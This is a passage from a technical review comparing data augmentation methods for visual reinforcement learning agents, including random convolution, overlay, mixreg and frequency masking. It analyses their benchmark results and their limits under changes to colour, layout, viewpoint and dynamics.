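| Stand | 770 | 942 | 933 | 873 | 795 | 961 |
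| Swing up pole | 586 | 837 | 832 | 485 | 606 | 782 |
| Catch ball | 365 | 961 | 959 | 318 | 659 | 871 |
| Spin | 776 | 977 | 972 | 533 | 764 | 808 |
| Mean | 603 | 895 | 889 | 578 | 687 | 848 |

On new colours, the two perturbations perform about equally well. The largest gap is 11 points, well within the variation between runs. This may be because a photograph also tints the image under it, so the network can't rely on exact colours with either method.

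On easy video, overlay scored higher than convolution on every task, although its lead on spinning is within the noise. Overlay raised the average score by 270 points over DrQ, and convolution raised it by 109. Most of convolution's gain came from catching the ball and spinning. On the two tasks with the walking robot, convolution scored slightly below DrQ, but there were too few runs to conclude that it did harm.

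SODA, an earlier method, shows the same pattern, with random convolution giving a large benefit on colours and essentially none on video. SODA learns values from clean images and uses altered ones only in a separate task that trains the network to represent both alike. With random convolution, it averaged 850 on colours and 583 on easy video, where DrQ scored 578. With overlay, it averaged 826 on colours and 810 on easy video.

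Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm and tested it in 25 scenes that changed the colours, lighting, background and camera position together. Using random convolution in SVEA raised the success rate from 60% to 89% for reaching a mark and from 26% to 48% for pushing a cube to a mark. When they added random convolution directly to DrQ, the arm succeeded at pushing the cube in only 12% of test attempts and 13% in training. Because the scenes changed so much at once, it is unclear how much of the benefit relates to the background.

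### How much does one perturbation cover?

The hard video test is much more difficult. *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports scores on it for both versions of SVEA. Convolution averaged 361 and overlay 468, compared with 139 for DrQ. Convolution scored higher than overlay on two of the five tasks, by 413 to 403 on catching the ball and by 430 to 335 on spinning. So random convolution does help against video, but both versions scored about half or less of what they had scored on new colours.

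Huang and colleagues argue that one perturbation can't prepare an agent for all these tests, because each test alters different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies represent an image's broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent its fine detail. Using 500,000 frames from the pole task, the team compared the training scene with four test settings and found that the frequencies that changed most were different in each setting. A perturbation that makes an agent rely less on fine detail may therefore not help in a test that changes broad areas.

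Their own method, Spectrum Random Masking, removes a random band of frequencies from each observation. With $F$ for the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its frequencies, it computes

$$\hat{F} = M\cdot F(o) + (1-M)\cdot F(Z)$$

and turns the result back into an image. The mask $M$ is 0 in a thin ring of frequencies and 1 everywhere else, and $Z$ is an empty image in the default version. The band changes from batch to batch, so the policy can't depend on any one range of frequencies. Huang and colleagues apply the masking to half of the batches. These are the averages over the five tasks:

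| Method | Hard colour | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| DrQ with masking | 833 | 754 | 227 |
| SVEA, convolution | 895 | 688 | 361 |
| SVEA, convolution and masking | 935 | 855 | 438 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |
| SVEA, overlay and masking | 911 | 896 | 581 |

Masking added 167 points to convolution's score on easy video, enough to match overlay alone. This fits the argument that convolution alone covers too few kinds of change. It is weaker evidence for the frequency explanation, since adding almost any second perturbation makes the training images more varied. On hard video, masking lowered convolution's scores from 413 to 339 on catching the ball and from 430 to 335 on spinning.

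One variant of the masking resembles mixreg. It fills the masked ring of frequencies with the same frequencies from another observation in the batch. The action and reward switch to those of the other observation if $r_2^2 - r_1^2$ exceeds 0.5, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ring's inner and outer radii. But neither radius can exceed 0.5, so the difference is never above 0.25 and the action and reward never switch. Huang and colleagues found that this variant beat the baseline, but that erasing the frequencies worked better. This would make sense if other observations from the same scene add little new information.

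### Alternating convolution and overlay

If convolution and overlay cover different changes, an agent could train on both. A July 2026 paper, *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, does this by choosing one at random for each batch. Its method, T2RD, splits the network's representation of an image into one part for the task and another for incidental appearance, and gives the policy only the first. To encourage this split, T2RD trains the task part to stay the same when the image changes and to predict what the agent will see next.

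The paper compares the perturbations on three tasks (spinning, swinging up the pole and standing), with these average scores:

| Perturbation in T2RD | Hard colour | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Overlay only | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| Alternating | 935 | 928 | 818 |

Convolution scores higher than overlay when colours change, but overlay scores much higher on video backgrounds. Alternating them gave the best score on every task in every setting. The gain on hard video is surprisingly large given how badly convolution does there alone, possibly because a video changes both colours and shapes. Overlay teaches the network to ignore unfamiliar shapes but leaves half of the original colour in every pixel, while convolution makes those colours unreliable.

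Adding even a small share of a second perturbation seems to help. On the spinning task, T2RD scored 464 on hard video with overlay in every batch and 703 when a tenth of the batches used convolution instead. With convolution in every batch it scored 227, which rose to 459 when a tenth of the batches used overlay. An even split did best, at 833. On easy video, scores were nearly equal for overlay shares between 50% and 90%, so the exact mixture matters less when the test is easier.

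Alternation can also be used with methods other than T2RD. Adding it to five of them raised their hard video scores in nine of ten cases. SVEA went from 335 to 650 on spinning and from 393 to 592 on the pole. In the remaining case, a method that uses saliency maps to find the pixels that matter fell from 822 to 746 on spinning. The paper suggests that different perturbations can interfere with each other. According to *VIGOR*, Liu and colleagues (2023) address a similar problem, in which differently altered copies of an image can push the network's weights in conflicting directions. Their method detects these conflicts and accounts for them when it combines the updates.

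The choice of tasks makes T2RD's results look better than they are overall. The comparison of perturbations covers only the three tasks on which T2RD beat every other method on hard video. On walking, T2RD scored 444, while the saliency method scored 739. On catching the ball, it scored 616, while a method with an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet scored 786. The comparison doesn't show whether alternation would help on these two tasks.

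### Does the choice stop mattering once internal states agree?

*VIGOR*, from October 2026, seems to conflict with all this, because it attributes its agent's robustness to consistent representations, whatever the perturbation. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts how its internal representation of the scene will change after each action, and it uses these predictions to plan. A strange background distorts the representation, and the error can grow with each predicted step. VIGOR therefore alters half of each batch strongly, by default with overlay, and shifts the rest slightly. It then trains the world model to make predictions from the altered images that match the representations of slightly shifted ones:

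$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}} = \big\lVert d(\hat{z}_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{z}_t$ is the current representation, which may come from an altered image, $a_t$ is the action, $d$ is the world model's prediction, and $z_{t+1}$ is the representation of the next image, shifted only slightly. Another loss brings the representations of slightly shifted and strongly altered versions of the same frame closer together.

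The comparison in which overlay, random convolution and frequency masking all did well covers only three tasks: spinning, walking and making a simulated cheetah run. That is a small number for such a general claim, but the way the scores combine different tests is a bigger problem.

VIGOR's average covers seven kinds of change, only one of which is a video background. The other six change the colour of the robot, background or light; move the light; set it circling; or shift the camera. If replacing overlay with convolution lowered the video score by 350 points and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 50. In a separate breakdown, the paper reports that the convolution version does well on colours but "drops sharply" on video backgrounds.

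So VIGOR and SVEA agree that convolution can handle new colours and that overlay is better for video. They differ in how they summarize the results. An average over mostly colour and lighting changes makes the perturbations look interchangeable, but a separate score for video shows a difference between them.

Other experiments in VIGOR support a weaker version of its claim. On two control tasks, removing both consistency losses reduced the average score from 823 to 627, so consistency matters. But using only slight shifts, with no overlay, also reduced it, to 690, and reduced the score on two robot-arm tasks from 238 to 113. The agent therefore needs some strong perturbation as well as consistent representations. Altering every image strongly, with no slight shifts, gave the lowest score on the control tasks, 399. This agrees with SVEA's approach of keeping some images free of strong perturbations.

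Video is also where VIGOR does worst relative to its competitors. It had the highest average on all six control tasks, but the best method on hard video backgrounds was SimGRL, which trains with a shifted form of overlay. SimGRL reached a normalized score of about 0.79 on those backgrounds, while the unmodified world-model agent that VIGOR builds on reached about 0.05. SimGRL's average over all seven kinds of change was 710, however, below VIGOR's 778. Training on images that resemble the test evidently helps a great deal with that test, but less with the others.

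Some recent methods avoid the need to choose a perturbation, and *VIGOR* describes one by Batra and Sukhatme (2025) that uses no altered images. It separates the representation into distinct factors and maps unfamiliar observations back to ones like those in training, using an associative memory that retrieves stored patterns similar to its input. In principle, this could work for a background that neither convolution nor overlay imitates, but *VIGOR*'s experiments do not include the method.

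## Which changes at test time can neither method imitate?

Random convolution recolours a frame and changes its fine texture, and mixreg lays one recorded frame over another. Neither can move a pit, tilt the camera or make gravity stronger. An agent may still cope with such changes, because a network can sometimes handle changes that were absent from its training. Mixreg, for instance, raised scores on Procgen levels with new layouts. A separate limitation of random convolution is that it can remove information the agent needs.

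### When colour is the only clue

Suppose a red coin earns a reward and a blue coin of the same shape ends the episode. They lie side by side on a black background, and the game chooses at random which one goes on the left. The task is easy on clean frames, but on randomly filtered frames an agent without memory provably can do no better than guess.

Inside a coin, each output channel of the filter is a randomly weighted sum of red, green and blue. If the weights are 0.5 for red and −0.2 for blue, a pure red coin becomes 0.5 and a pure blue one becomes −0.2. Both weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the swapped values are equally likely. Any filtered image of the two coins is therefore as likely to come from one arrangement as from the other.

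The same holds for any two colours $u$ and $v$ of equal length, where a colour's length is the square root of the sum of its squared red, green and blue values. Write $a$ for the three weights of one output channel, each normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The coins become $a\cdot u$ and $a\cdot v$, with

$$\mathbb{E}[(a\cdot u)^2]=s^2\lVert u\rVert^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(a\cdot v)^2]=s^2\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(a\cdot u)(a\cdot v)]=s^2\,u\cdot v.$$

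These three quantities fully describe a pair of jointly normal numbers with mean zero. If $\lVert u\rVert=\lVert v\rVert$, swapping the coins changes none of them, so the randomized colours are exchangeable. This holds for the whole colour because the three output channels are independent. It also holds at the coins' edges, because a reflection that swaps $u$ and $v$ leaves black and the distribution of the kernel weights unchanged.

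Ordinary colours can have nearly equal lengths. With each channel on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard web colours "gold" (1.00, 0.84, 0) and "silver" (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) have lengths of 1.31 and 1.30. If the lengths differ a lot, the agent gets a partial clue, because the longer colour usually produces larger outputs. With pure red and a blue half as bright, an agent that always picked the coin with the larger outputs would be right about 86% of the time.

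Averaging over ten filters at test time does not help, since none of the ten filtered images shows which coin is which. The feature-matching loss could make things worse. For a clean frame, this loss is lowest when the frame's features equal the average of the features over all its filtered versions. That average is the same for both arrangements, so the loss pushes the network to treat the two clean frames alike as well.

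### Clean frames, position and reference colours

An agent can still learn the coins' true colours from clean frames. If a share $\alpha$ of the frames is clean and the agent guesses on the rest, it picks the right coin with probability

$$\alpha+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\alpha),$$

which is 55% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 75% at $\alpha=0.5$. Lee and colleagues suggest adjusting the share of clean frames for extreme cases. More clean frames also mean less practice with new colours.

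Position can replace colour entirely. If the good coin is always on the left, the agent never needs to tell red from blue.

A third object of known colour $b$ also helps if $u\cdot b$ and $v\cdot b$ differ. A red wall always turns the same colour as the red coin, so the agent can take whichever coin matches the wall. A grey wall doesn't help the agent tell pure red from pure blue, but it does help tell gold from silver, because a silver coin stays a brighter or darker version of the wall and a gold one doesn't. With three reference objects whose colours are not combinations of one another, a network could in principle work out the filter's 3×3 colour matrix and undo it. However, this works only while the reference objects keep their usual colours, and random convolution is meant to prepare the agent for unfamiliar ones.

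### Gold and silver coins, keys and doors

Lee and colleagues concede that their method would fail if an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones with the same shape but a different colour. They say it could still work if something else, such as shape, distinguished the objects.

To test this, Lee and colleagues modified CoinRun so that the agent had to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones. The agents trained on one fixed map and then played it with new backgrounds. The agent with random convolution learned the task and did much better than plain PPO on the new backgrounds. Lee and colleagues explain that it could use other information, such as location. In a fixed map, an agent can succeed by learning where to jump, without comparing the coins' colours. It could also have judged those colours against the character and the ground, since only the background changed. The result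 therefore doesn't refute the two-coin example. A better test would swap the coins at random between episodes.

Their other example is a DeepMind Lab puzzle in which coloured keys open doors of the same colour. They argue that random convolution should do no harm here, because a red key and a red door still match after filtering. This is correct, and follows from the same algebra, since the filter turns equal colours into equal colours. But in this puzzle the agent only has to tell whether two colours are the same, while in the coin example it has to know which colour is which, and a random filter does not preserve that.

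Lee and colleagues argue from the key-and-door case but do not test it, and their argument has a practical problem. In a first-person maze, the agent may see the key long before the door, so it would have to remember the key's filtered colour. But their test procedure draws new filters for every observation, so the key might look purple when the agent picks it up and the matching door green when the agent reaches it.

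Mixreg leaves most colour information intact because most of its blends are close to a real frame, but it gives the agent little practice with new colours. Every blended pixel lies between two recorded ones, so if every training sky is blue or grey, no blend of two skies is orange.

### Texture as information

Xu and colleagues warn that fine texture is useful for many vision tasks, especially for telling apart closely related categories when image style does not change. A network that ignores texture may do worse on such tasks. Their results on photographs support the warning. Accuracy fell when they penalized inconsistent answers, and ordinary fine-tuning also did slightly worse (84.5% or 85.6% instead of 86.8%) when it started from a network pretrained with random convolutions. When an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, the pretrained networks classified it by shape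 in 48% or 55% of cases, compared with 25% for the ordinary network.

Some textures survive a random filter. The filter multiplies the contrast of grey stripes one pixel wide by a sum of its kernel weights with alternating signs. This sum has the same distribution as the plain sum that multiplies the contrast between flat regions. In a given output channel, the stripes therefore become fainter in about 68% of draws and stronger in the rest, but they keep their direction and spacing unless the contrast falls to almost nothing.

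An agent that had to tell lightly scratched ice from heavily scratched ice by the strength of the scratches would lose a reliable cue, while one that used their direction would often be fine. In the work covered here, the harm from ignoring texture has been measured only in image classification, and it is expected but not measured in reinforcement learning.

### Layout: no object moves

Each output pixel of a 3×3 filter depends only on input pixels at most one step away. A kernel with all its weight in one corner shifts the whole picture one pixel diagonally, which is the furthest a 3×3 filter can move an object. Mixreg doesn't move objects at all. If one frame has a pit at column 20 and another has one at column 40, their blend has a faint pit at each of those columns and none at column 30.

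Ma and colleagues expect colour-based augmentation to fail on the Procgen maze game Chaser because its levels look alike but become harder. Network randomization scored far below PPO on Chaser, but that result does not show whether layout was the reason.

Moving objects correctly requires more than editing pixels, because the right action usually changes too. Lin, Rojas and Au (2025), in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, show what it takes. Their program receives separate sets of three-dimensional points for the gripper and each object. It can therefore change the positions of the gripper and the block and adjust the recorded movement to match. In the simplest version, with $s$ for the state, $a$ for the action and $g$ for a rotation or shift, this is valid only if

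$$T(s,a,s')=T(gs,ga,gs')\quad\text{and}\quad R(s,a)=R(gs,ga),$$

where $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and $R$ is the reward. In other words, rotating the scene and the command together must not change what happens. Their full method allows a different transformation at each time step, and leaves a state alone when no such change is valid. An ordinary screen image does not come divided into objects, so neither random convolution nor mixreg has the information to do this.

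### Robots and higher tables

A robot experiment gives indirect evidence that practice with visual changes does little for changes in layout. Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies via Data Augmentation*, trained robot arms on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, which a program had multiplied from a small number of human ones. For each policy, Wang varied one feature of the simulator during data collection, then tested it with each feature varied in turn. These are the average success rates in percent:

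| Varied in the test | Nothing extra varied in training | Camera varied | Lighting varied | Table texture varied | Table height varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 25 | 77 | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Lighting colour | 56 | 28 | 76 | 45 | 63 |
| Table texture | 12 | 8 | 16 | 75 | 18 |
| Table height | 50 | 17 | 53 | 39 | 73 |

Training with one kind of variation helped mainly on tests of that variation. Varying the table's texture, the closest match to random convolution, raised success with varied textures from 12% to 75%, but success with varied table heights fell from 50% to 39%. Varying the lighting left success with varied heights almost unchanged, at 53%.

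These numbers give little support to Wang's conclusion that the different kinds of variation reinforce one another. In seven of the 12 cases where the training and test variations differed, success was lower than with no added variation, and the largest gain was seven points. Training with camera variation lowered success in all three of the other tests, possibly because it made the tasks harder to learn in general.

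The study used neither random convolution nor mixreg, and its policies learned by imitation rather than trial and error, so it only indirectly supports the expectation that recolouring won't prepare a robot for a higher table.

### Viewpoint

In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) distinguish photometric changes, which alter colour or light, from geometric changes, which rotate or shift the scene. Random convolution and random overlay are photometric. They argue that researchers had overlooked failures under geometric changes because most existing benchmarks tested mainly colours and backgrounds. Their benchmark, DMC-GB2, extends DMControl-GB with scenes that are rotated, shifted or both.

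Almuzairee and colleagues found that SVEA, which had handled new colours well, largely failed on rotated and shifted scenes, even when its training images included rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels. SVEA's policy trains only on clean images, so it relies on the image-processing layers it shares with the value network to handle altered ones. The researchers argue that these layers can learn to produce the same output for a recoloured image as for the original, but not for a rotated one.

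This claim is sound in practice. When an image shifts, the output of a convolutional layer shifts with it, so the later layers have to learn what the shifted pattern means. The claim isn't true of every possible network, since a network that ignored its input would give the same output for any rotation.

Their remedy, SADA, also trains the policy on altered images, but still uses clean ones to judge its actions and compute value targets. It averaged 690 on the geometric tests and 658 on the photometric ones. When the value network was trained only on clean images, the geometric score fell only to 655, but the photometric score fell to 432. Training the policy directly on rotated and shifted images was therefore enough for most of the geometric gain.

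Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on geometric alterations, photometric alterations or both, but did not report how the agents trained only on photometric alterations did in the geometric tests. We can prove that random convolution never produces a rotated scene, but we can only expect that agents trained with it would fail on one. That expectation is fairly safe, because plain DrQ, which trained only with small shifts, failed these tests, and SVEA failed them despite training with rotations.

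Mixreg's effect on shifted images is harder to judge. In a game whose camera follows the character, recorded frames already show objects at many positions, so an agent may cope with a modest shift with or without mixreg. Mixreg can't imitate a tilted camera if every training frame is upright, because blending two upright frames doesn't produce a tilted one.

### Dynamics: the same picture, a different outcome

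Neither random convolution nor mixreg can imitate a change in gravity, because both reuse outcomes from the training game, which all follow the same physics. If stronger gravity makes jumps shorter, the frame just before a jump can still look exactly as it did in training. An agent that sees only that frame must choose the same action in both games, so if the right action is to jump in one and step back in the other, it will be wrong in at least one of them, whatever image filter is used. An agent with memory could notice that it is falling faster, but it needs experience with different levels of gravity to learn how to respond.

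Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that a version of their method helped with new dynamics. They tested it on CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a cart, and Hopper, where it has to make a one-legged robot hop forward. In both tasks, the agent receives numbers such as positions and speeds instead of images. At every training iteration, they multiplied each of these numbers by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

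For CartPole, the agent trained with the standard settings, including a pushing force of 10. The test used forces of 1 to 5 or 15 to 20, along with poles that were much shorter or longer and much lighter or heavier. For Hopper, the training masses ran from 1 to 5 and the test masses from 6 to 8. The randomized agents did better than the ordinary ones in the unseen settings and about as well in the familiar ones. Lee and colleagues show these results only as graphs, from three runs of each method.

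Scaling the inputs trains the agent to act well when its readings are off by up to 20%, but it does not change how the cart or the robot responds to a push. It can still help with new dynamics because, for a controller that pushes in proportion to its inputs, multiplying all of them by 1.2 has the same effect as fitting a motor that is 20% stronger. A policy that tolerates such errors can also tolerate some other changes in the machine, though most of the CartPole test changes were far larger than 20%.

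The experiment therefore suggests that noise in an agent's inputs can make its control more robust. It provides little evidence about random convolution, because recolouring an image has no comparable link to force or mass.

### When a blended target is wrong

Mixreg gives a blended frame the weighted average of two value targets. Most blends have no true value in any game, so the average usually can't be right or wrong. It can mislead the agent, though, when a blend resembles a frame the agent might meet. The two cases below are inferred from the formula rather than from measured failures.

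The first case is a blend of two frames that call for opposite actions. Suppose one frame has an obstacle on the left, so the agent should go right, and another has an obstacle on the right, so it should go left. Both have a value of 0.9 because the way out is clear. An even blend of the two has a faint obstacle on each side and a target value of 0.9. But in a real frame with both sides blocked, the agent might be trapped, and the value would be close to zero. If the obstacles in a new level are pale, that trap could look much like the blend.

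Mixreg takes the action from the frame with the larger weight, so its policy learns one of the two sensible actions. A version for robots that also averaged the actions could be worse. If the robot should steer left around a post in one frame and right in the other, averaging the two evenly would send it straight into the post. Near-even blends are uncommon with mixreg's usual setting, though, which limits the harm.

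A small object that decides the outcome causes a different problem, and lopsided blends do not avoid it. Take two frames that are identical except for a projectile a few pixels wide. The value is 0.8 without it and 0.2 with it, because the agent is about to be hit. If the frame with the projectile has weight $c$, the projectile appears at a fraction $c$ of its normal contrast, and the target is

$$0.8(1-c)+0.2c = 0.8-0.6c.$$

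At $c=0.1$ the target is 0.74. But a real projectile that is hard to see, perhaps because of fog or new artwork, is just as dangerous as a bright one, so the true value would still be 0.2. Mixreg trains the value function to give an object with 10% of its normal visibility only 10% of its normal importance. Mixreg rarely pairs two frames this similar, but a faint projectile from any losing frame has a similar effect on the target.

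The scores on unseen levels collected by Ma and colleagues give no sign that this is a serious problem in ordinary Procgen levels, even in the shooting games, where it should show up. Mixreg scored 32.4 on Starpilot against PPO's 24.7, and 8.2 on Bossfight against 7.7. These games draw their projectiles at normal contrast in both training and test levels, so the results are not evidence of what would happen in fog.

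In the same results, mixreg scores below PPO on only two of the 16 games, Dodgeball and Maze. PPO's printed 11.7 on Dodgeball is almost certainly a misprint for 1.7, which is also mixreg's score. On Maze, mixreg scores 5.2 and PPO scores 5.7. Blending two mazes overlaps their walls, so the open route in one may be blocked in the other. This fits the argument about misleading targets, but the difference is only about two standard errors, and one such result among 16 games could easily be chance.
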